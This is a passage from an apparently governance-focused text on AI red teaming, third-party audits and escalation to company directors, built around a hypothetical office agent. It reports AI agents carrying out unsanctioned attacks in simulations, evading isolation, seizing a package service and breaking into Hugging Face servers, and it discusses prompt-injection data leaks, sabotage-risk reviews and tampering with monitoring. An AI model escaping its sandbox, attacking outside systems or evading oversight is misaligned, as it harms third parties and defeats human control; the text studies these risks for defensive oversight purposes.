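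AISI had also tested Astra before the release, and it published a less flattering result on 28 September. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks during a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated environment, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

Both results can be correct because the tests differed. OpenAI simulated its staff's everyday coding tasks. AISI chose a situation in which AI agents had recently misbehaved, and AISI also switched off the classifiers that should block such attacks. But someone who had read only OpenAI's overview would not have expected AISI's finding.

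The institute's next tests measured what the models could do when asked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network that AISI has built. It has stronger security than the network AISI used in April and no planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

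GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. By the 95% standard used for the safety filter, this means a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

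The test conditions favoured the model. AISI had disabled the model's cyber safeguards and states in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public use. Thesis9 adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions are suitable for testing what the model can do, but a company that wants to know what its customers could do with a product would have to repeat the test with the safeguards on.

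### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

A red team can prove that a product has a weakness by finding one, but if it finds none, the product may be safe or the testers may have missed something. How much the ethics board should conclude from a test that finds nothing depends on how likely the testers were to find a weakness if there was one.

Suppose the ethics board thinks there is a 50% chance that the office agent has a serious weakness, and then the red team finds nothing:

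| Chance that the red team would find the weakness | Chance that the agent still has one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 95% | 5% |

The 44% in the first row is the chance that there is a weakness and the testers miss it (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4), divided by the total chance that they find nothing (0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9). Finding nothing lowers the ethics board's estimate of the chance of a weakness only slightly after a hurried test, but a lot after an excellent one.

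Nobody knows the figure in the left column, but the ethics board can estimate it roughly. The engineers could put five previously corrected weaknesses back into the test version without telling the red team. A clean result on everything else means little if the testers find only one of the five, and more if they find all five, provided that the old weaknesses were about as hard to find as a new one would be.

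The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that risks are not necessarily low just because a red team found none. Testers often miss faults, especially if they have limited access or resources. The findings also depend on the testers' instructions. Feffer and colleagues concluded in 2026 that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

A clean result also goes out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Zero Energy challenge every time, but its successor never did. The security firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of its "Elite" challenges, which use real software and hardware. That could change with the next model or with more computing power. If the office agent's supplier replaces the underlying model, the company needs a new test, even if its own engineers have changed nothing.

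The ethics board should be somewhat suspicious if the red team finds no problems with the office agent. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise companies to assume that a model that reads untrusted text can produce any output, and that a model with access to private information can reveal it. The board should therefore also ask the red team how much damage a successful attack could do, and whether a simple limit, such as requiring user approval for new addresses, would contain it.

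### The criticism that red teaming is theatre

In the best-known criticism, a 2024 paper, Feffer and colleagues argued that companies and policymakers were presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk, which came close to "security theater". The six exercises they compared differed in purpose, testers, resources and what happened afterwards. All six found problems, but only half published examples of harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. There was still no agreement on what red teaming was, yet 98% of respondents in a survey led by Schuett, which the paper cites, agreed that leading AI laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models.

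The finding about releases is weaker than it looks, because Feffer and colleagues had to rely on public reports, and a company that abandons a model after a red team's warning has little reason to publish a report about it. Releasing a model after fixing it can also be the right decision. The stronger criticism is that the reports often did not make clear whether the fixes had worked.

Companies have accepted some of the criticism. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming is no "panacea" and that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Bullwinkel and colleagues welcome scepticism and respond mainly with practical advice. Even the critics found that in every case red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to the claims people make for red teaming, and want companies to do it more systematically.

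Efforts to set standards have followed. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to red-teaming methods in September 2024. The EU code of practice and a risk management profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both call for independent outside assessors under certain conditions. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still found little consensus in 2026 on how outside assessors should work, what they should cover, or how companies should disclose and act on the results.

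In the meantime, an ethics board can use the list of questions in the 2024 paper as a checklist. The questions cover what happens before, during and after an exercise, including who will carry out each fix and how anyone will know that it worked. According to the 2026 study, a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions given to the red team, so the ethics board should attach the brief to the report.

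### A brief for the office agent

The ethics board has to start at once. If it signs the contract in the first week, the red team can test in weeks two and three, the engineers can fix what it finds in week four, and the retest can take place in week five. That leaves a week for the decision. The brief could read:

> Find out whether a stranger who can only send email to a user can make the office agent send a confidential file, or its contents, to an outside address. Test the complete product for seven working days with the safety filter on and for two days with it off, then spend one day looking for any other way the agent could harm people who never chose to use it. Use only the test mailboxes we give you, and stop at once if a message reaches a real person. Report any leak the same day to the ethics board's contact and the engineer on duty, and to nobody else. Try each successful attack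 50 times and tell us how often it works, whom it would harm and what would limit the damage. We will treat any leak you can reproduce with the filter on as serious. List what you tried without success, what you suspected but could not exploit, and what you did not test. Send your report to the ethics board and the product team at the same time; neither may edit it. After the fixes, return for two days to repeat your attacks and try variants. You will receive the same fee whatever you find, and you may publish your conclusions 90 days after the report, without details that would help an attacker.

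## Commissioning a third-party audit

A red team looks for any weakness it can find. An auditor starts from criteria that somebody has written down, gathers evidence on whether the company meets them, and gives an opinion. For the office agent, the criteria could look like this:

| Criterion | Evidence the auditor gathers |
|---|---|
| The agent sends files only to addresses that the user has approved | Logs from 1,000 test tasks on the release version |
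| The assessment team ran the tests cited in the risk register, on the version customers will get | Original test records, and a sample of tests that the auditor repeats |
| Every red hazard has a safeguard, and somebody has retested it | The register, the engineers' change records and interviews |

The auditor might conclude that the company meets the second and third criteria but not the first, because the agent sent a file to an unapproved address in 4 of the 1,000 tasks.

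An audit can support a positive conclusion much better than a red team's failure to find problems can, but the conclusion covers only the criteria the auditor checked. An auditor who had checked only whether OpenAI ran its tests properly would probably not have objected to the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because none of the tests measured sycophancy.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits for companies whose general-purpose AI is at most a year behind the best available. The auditor would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep access to information that the company does not publish. Some of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing.

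### Governance, model and application audits

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual division of AI audits into three types. A governance audit examines how a company works, a model audit examines a model before it becomes part of a product, and an application audit examines the finished product.

For the office agent, a governance audit could check whether a manager can lower a severity rating without leaving a record. A model audit would examine the underlying model and would need the supplier's agreement. An application audit would cover the agent as customers will use it, with its mailbox access, permissions and safety filter.

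Mökander and colleagues argue that these audits give effective assurance only when somebody coordinates them. If the governance auditor finds that managers quietly lower ratings, the application auditor should rely less on the risk register.

Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to judge the company as a whole. They worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about its overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen, and each could affect the office agent:

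- The auditor examines the best-behaved version. The public agent passes, but an important customer has one with weaker limits.
- The product changes after the audit. An engineer relaxes the filter or connects the agent to a new tool, and the opinion no longer applies.
- Safe parts form an unsafe whole. The model refuses harmful requests in a chat, but does harm once it can read a stranger's email and send files.
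- The auditor checks security at the front door only. Customers log in safely, while copies of their mail lie on a poorly protected test server.

An opinion should therefore name the version it covers and the changes that would make it lapse.

The proposal deliberately leaves out companies that only build on other companies' models, such as the developer of the office agent. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of such a company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. The ethics board should ask the supplier for any audit report in the first week, because its own auditor can conclude less without one.

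### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same opinion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety classifiers on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between the documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
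| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Test logs, decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, and the company's premises at short notice | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

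The costs are rough estimates for developers of the most advanced AI. A narrow audit of an office product should be cheaper, though it could still exceed what an ethics board can spend without approval.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the company says, and might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and might report that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release gate. The second report is much more useful to an ethics board, whose members have already read the company's account and want to know if it is true.

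Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year. They hoped AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. They note that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

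With six weeks left, the office agent can get AAL-1 at best. But its auditor can also use two AAL-2 methods at modest cost: repeating a sample of the company's tests and checking that customers will receive the version that was tested.

### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped working for their clients

Even an auditor with excellent access may prefer not to report bad news to a paying client. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

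Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the rules looked strict in other ways. Auditors needed suitable degrees, could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence over a false report.

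*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, per audit. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, and most plants in the study made textiles, so some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010:

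1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

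Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made back-checks at some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

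"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned at random. The new rules therefore did not simply attract more honest firms. Picking a firm with a good reputation is not enough if its incentives are bad.

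Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. It was smaller, at 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations, when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants with small violations had little reason to clean up, even after the auditor reported those violations.

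Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but all auditors under the new rules became eligible at once, so the researchers had no randomized comparison. The trial also lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might have started to collude if it had run longer.

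### What an ethics board can copy

An ethics board that picks an audit firm and pays it from company funds is uncomfortably close to the old rules in Gujarat. The product team can no longer dismiss the auditor, which is an improvement, but an audit firm that wants more work from the company still has a reason to please it. The board members who choose the firm are also company employees.

| Change in Gujarat | What an ethics board could do | What would still be missing |
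|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Draw lots among three qualified firms | Somebody at the company decides who qualifies |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Ask the directors for a budget covering several years, and fix each fee in advance | The money still comes from the company |
| Back-checks | Have a second firm repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version | Interviews and judgements are hard to repeat |
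| Pay for accuracy | Pay a bonus if the second firm gets similar results | Many questions about governance have no single correct answer |
| A regulator that could close a plant | Take the opinion to the directors | An ethics board usually cannot impose penalties |

The budget is probably the easiest place to start. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use funding as leverage over an ethics board. They prefer indirect funding, as at Meta, which funds the trust behind its Oversight Board several years in advance. An internal ethics board cannot be that independent of the company, but a budget that managers cannot cut after a bad report would help.

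The fee also has to be high enough. An ethics board that accepts the cheapest of three offers may get an unreliable audit, as the plants in Gujarat did for 24,000 rupees. The board should ask each firm how many days the work will take and who will do it.

Back-checks suit AI tests well because a company can keep an exact copy of the office agent for the second firm to test. In Gujarat, by contrast, pollution could change between the auditor's visit and the engineers'. Because the agent's answers vary, the firms should compare success rates rather than single results.

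Reputation might make some of this unnecessary. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have better incentives in a market with only a few firms, since each has more to lose from a scandal. They add that recent American experience shows these incentives are not enough without oversight.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties to the company, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. By that standard, an audit that an ethics board pays for with company funds can provide moderate assurance at most.

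### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In each review, METR examines whether the evidence supports an argument that Anthropic has made.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. METR saw drafts with and without the parts Anthropic planned to withhold from the public, so it could judge whether the published version left out anything important.

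Anthropic wrote a similar report about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR reviewed that version and then a revised one from 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says the later version generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. Publishing both reviews helps readers see what changed during the company's discussions with its reviewer.

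METR was more critical of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the company's report does not adequately support this claim. Here too, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and promised another if changes in Anthropic's final wording affected METR's opinion.

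This verdict means that the report does not give readers enough reason to accept Anthropic's conclusion. It does not mean that the risk is high. An ethics board often needs this kind of judgement, because the assessment team's low rating may be correct even if the reasons for it are poor. In that case, the team has to find better evidence or admit that it does not know how high the risk is.

The reviews have limits as models for an audit. METR started from documents that Anthropic had written and depended on the company for non-public evidence. A reviewer could easily miss an error outside those documents.

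For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. An ethics board sees only its own company, whereas a reviewer who sees several can notice that one of them lacks a safeguard the others have.

### Scope and access at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers from AI safety organisations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions and does not measure OpenAI against a standard, so it is not an audit in the strict sense. But it describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, and an ethics board could use them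 as a checklist.

**Scope.** The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. OpenAI requested the question on whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, whether the company's investigation and planned remedies were adequate, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

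OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The visits lasted six days in total.

At first, the researchers had about 285 records of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. On their last visit, they received a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that the records covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, but they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

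The auditors first thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. They learned it was an agent's name only on their third visit, when they had more data. A company that offers an auditor one short visit and a hand-picked sample may get a report with many such mistakes, even if everyone involved is honest.

METR could always describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. As a safeguard, METR stated at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions without disclosing the removal in the text. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

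METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models because nobody could read so many long records in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its work but were not confident that they would have caught one.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage others from inviting investigators. This pressure influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, although METR stands by its conclusions. An assessor that takes no money can still depend on a company for access. Random assignment of auditors removed a similar pressure in Gujarat, because a plant could not turn its auditor away.

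The ethics board should negotiate access and publication before it agrees on a fee. The contract should entitle the auditor to ask for more data, extend the visit and say publicly if the company refuses. The company may correct factual errors, but the ethics board should receive both the uncorrected draft and the final report.

### What the law asks companies to disclose

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not require an outside audit. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third-party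 evaluators were involved. As the law is worded, a company could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none.

Companies that sign the EU code of practice commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose the most serious risks, in addition to doing their own tests. A company is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through this process, or if it looked for evaluators early and could not find suitable ones. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the company includes any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explains why it used no outside evaluators.

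The two sets of rules also differ in the risks they cover. According to Brundage and colleagues, the code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as addiction to AI. SB 53 fully covers only information security and leaves out the social harms.

Neither set of rules is likely to apply to the office agent's company, but they may help it indirectly because a large supplier has to disclose some information about outside assessment. The ethics board can read that disclosure and ask for the evaluators' reports.

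### Would the company have hired the auditor anyway?

Schuett and colleagues suggest that the ethics board could commission a third-party audit, but they object that a company open to an audit would commission one directly. The board might only repeat work that the company or another outsider has already done, which would add little and could be expensive.

METR's reviews lend this objection some support. Anthropic hired METR to review its reports without needing an internal ethics board, and METR then published an unfavourable verdict. If the office agent's assessment team had already arranged a good audit, the ethics board should not buy another. It could ask the team to add two criteria to the auditor's brief and have the auditor send its report to the team and the board at the same time, which would cost very little.

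A company's directors may want an audit while the product team, which has to meet the release date, does not. Even if everyone wants one, they may disagree about its scope. OpenAI gave METR more data than planned, but the agreement excluded the company's remedies and safeguards. An ethics board with its own budget could commission work on the questions such an agreement leaves out.

The objection is weakest for governance audits. Managers should not choose the auditor or write the criteria for an audit of whether they overrule safety ratings to meet deadlines. For the same reason, an ethics board should let the directors or internal audit commission any audit of its own work.

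A separate right to commission a review is useful only if somebody exercises it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors, may request an external review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and thought it should next time. The Trust may have had good reasons. A company could require its ethics board to commission an audit each year or explain in writing why it did not, so that the directors can at least question the decision.

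Nobody has planned an audit of the office agent, so a new one would not duplicate another, but there is little time to complete it. A firm that signs in the second week could spend weeks four and five repeating a random sample of the assessment team's tests, and then confirm that the version the red team retested is the one the company will release. The firm's opinion would lapse if the company changed the underlying model, the safety filter or the tools the agent can use. The governance audit can wait until after the release, when the auditor can examine how the company actually made the decision.

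## Reporting findings to the directors

By the end of the fifth week, the office agent's ethics board has a longer risk register, the results of the red team's retest and a draft opinion from the auditor. If these reveal a serious problem and the product team still wants to release on time, someone with authority over that team has to hear about it. The directors have this authority, but they depend on others to tell them what is happening.

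### Why directors need a second source

Part-time directors mostly read what executives have prepared, and information can get lost before it reaches them even if everyone is honest. The assessment team might report five of 17 hazards to the head of product, who mentions two to the chief executive, who tells the directors that testing is going well. People tend to leave out doubts and disagreements first because these take the longest to explain.

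Some directors at OpenAI came to distrust the chief executive's account. Tasha McCauley was a director from 2018 until November 2023, when the directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, she testified that she had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that he considered it unacceptable for a chief executive to give directors incomplete or unreliable information. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of events.

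Helen Toner, another director who voted to fire Altman, gave more detail on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

Altman disputed Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board of directors, pointed to a law firm's review, which had found that concerns about product safety did not cause the firing. That finding concerns why the directors acted and doesn't settle what they had been told beforehand. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check Toner's claims against it. The silence about ChatGPT may also have a fairly innocent explanation, since OpenAI released it as a research preview and hardly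 anyone expected it to become so popular. Even so, the episode is a good reason for directors to decide in advance which releases they want to hear about.

An ethics board with its own access to the directors could have told them about the release and described how the safety processes worked in practice. It could also do some of the investigating that part-time directors don't have time for. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the directors' Safety and Security Committee had any dedicated staff.

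### Three routes for a report

An ethics board can report through the chief executive, to the chief executive and the directors at the same time, or directly to a committee of directors that oversees risk.

| Route | Advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Through the chief executive | The person who can fix the problem fastest hears first and can correct errors | The chief executive can soften the report, delay it or leave it out |
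| To both at once | Nobody can edit the report before the directors read it, and management can still reply | Members may write more cautiously because their boss will read every word |
| Straight to a risk committee | It works even if the finding concerns the chief executive | Managers may stop sharing information with people who go behind their backs, and the committee may have to ask those managers for the facts anyway |

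The best default is for the ethics board to report its findings to the directors and the chief executive at the same time. The chief executive could have two days to attach a response, without changing the original report. The ethics board should still be able to report to the directors alone when a finding concerns the executives or someone has tried to suppress a report.

Ethics board members will find it easier to report directly to the directors if they are already used to doing so. The ethics board's chair could meet the risk committee twice a year without executives present, whether or not there is bad news. Internal audit departments often have a similar arrangement, in which they report to a committee of directors on their findings and to an executive on everyday administration.

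The case for this default is based on incentives. A company with a scrupulous chief executive would lose little by using the first route, but the directors cannot easily tell from the reports they receive whether theirs is scrupulous.

Directors will also stop reading if they receive too much. For the office agent, the ethics board could report any hazard still rated red a week before release, any disagreement with the assessment team lasting more than a week, and any incident in which the agent reaches a real person or system during a test.

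### OpenAI's chain of reporting

OpenAI's formal chain follows the first route. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the directors can reverse them.

The weak point is that the framework does not require the Safety Advisory Group to send the directors anything, even when the chief executive has rejected its advice. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports from the company's leadership. The group must document its decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. OpenAI could close much of the gap by sending the committee every rejected recommendation on the day of the rejection.

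The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 adds little on this point. For the European Union, OpenAI gives oversight of severe risks to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. Material changes to the framework go to those directors and to the Safety and Security Committee. The older framework's appendix still covers decisions about releases. The new framework's description of incident handling mentions notifying "appropriate internal teams" and the authorities, but not the directors.

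Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one and lists four commitments that it lacks. The texts support most of this criticism:

| Commitment that critics say is missing | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Are the critics right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping development at the Critical level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No such rule; OpenAI may approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes |
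| Working with outside testers | OpenAI "will" do so, but only if it thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Yes, but the old promise was already weak |
| Responsibilities of the Safety Advisory Group | The group approves threat models and assesses capabilities and safeguards | The group's advice informs the decision; the old appendix gives further detail | Partly, since that appendix covers the assessments but not the approval of threat models |
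| Covering models used only inside the company | Covers significant internal agents, and requires safeguards for Critical models during development | Mainly covers outside releases, and internal use in some cases | Yes |

OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, including where its practices go further than the law requires, although the phrase "watered-down version" could suggest that the new framework replaced it.

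The critics' best argument is that OpenAI's stricter promises are in a voluntary document, which it can change more freely than the new framework it has designated for SB 53. Under that law, a company that breaks its published framework can face penalties. Companies understandably promise less where a state can punish them for falling short, but directors should know which of a company's promises are enforceable and which are voluntary.

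### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's directors are entitled to more information, at least on paper. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Before a release that depends on this decision, they share the decision, the underlying report on the model's capabilities and the feedback they received with the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors can therefore see whether anyone objected. Anthropic has since started writing regular risk reports too, which the directors and the Trust can question between releases.

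Google DeepMind's AGI Futures Council puts some of Alphabet's directors in contact with senior managers. But a member of the Responsibility and Safety Council who disagrees with those managers would still need another way to reach the directors. It is unclear which disagreements, if any, must go to the AGI Futures Council.

### What a report does in law

A written report can also change the directors' legal position. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Under the Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors can be liable in two situations:

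- They made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring and reporting the company's central risks.
- They had such a system but consciously ignored it, for instance by disregarding clear warnings.

Shareholders rarely win these cases because they have to show bad faith. Directors who made an honest effort and got it wrong are not liable.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the most useful case for an ethics board. In 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. A shareholder sued, and a lower court dismissed the case. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because the complaint alleged that the directors had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to keep them informed about it. Managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the minutes of the directors'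 meetings recorded no discussion of them.

Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly told the directors about operations. The court did not think this was enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream. The decision allowed the case to continue but did not find the directors liable. The parties later settled for $60 million.

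An ethics board that reports to the directors on a fixed schedule could be part of the monitoring system that Blue Bell lacked. Its reports also make it much harder for directors to claim later that they did not know about a risk. If the office agent is the company's main product, directors cannot safely ignore a report that strangers can use the agent to steal contracts. A chatbot might be less central to a pharmacy chain's business, but patient safety would still be central.

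This legal effect can backfire if a cautious lawyer advises the ethics board to report by telephone, or to replace "serious" with "notable". The company should let lawyers add comments but not rewrite findings. Caremark protects the company and its shareholders, so the clients whose contracts leak cannot sue under it. If directors read the report, discuss it properly and decide in good faith to accept the risk, they have probably met their duty, even if the decision turns out badly.

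The EU code of practice on AI asks companies that sign it to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, for example to a committee of directors, and to have someone check on the overseers' behalf whether risk management works. It also asks companies to protect staff who raise concerns from retaliation.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report a serious danger. The company must give the employee monthly updates, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person does not receive it. The office agent's company is probably too small for these duties, but it could copy the procedure cheaply. Urgent matters should not wait for a quarterly report, as the break-in at Hugging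 Face shows.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of escalation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The AI agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. Instead, they communicated through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers.

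In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several occasions on which staff noticed something:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
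| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity led investigators to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face; it told the public on 21 July |

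The break-in took place mainly between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July looks very different with all the information in one place. Someone who knew only about the crash could reasonably have treated it as a security fault, and the engineers had closed the route they knew about. But two groups of staff had already seen the message board. Their combined observations showed that supposedly isolated agents had been cooperating for weeks and had repeatedly got around their limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board. The company also concedes in the technical report, quoted in Sabin's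 *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

An ethics board could have helped only if staff had a reason to report to it. Neither the team in May nor the responders in June needed its approval. OpenAI's formal process mostly starts when the company plans a release, but the model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Preparedness Framework allows an urgent review when a severe risk develops quickly, but somebody has to recognise the risk first.

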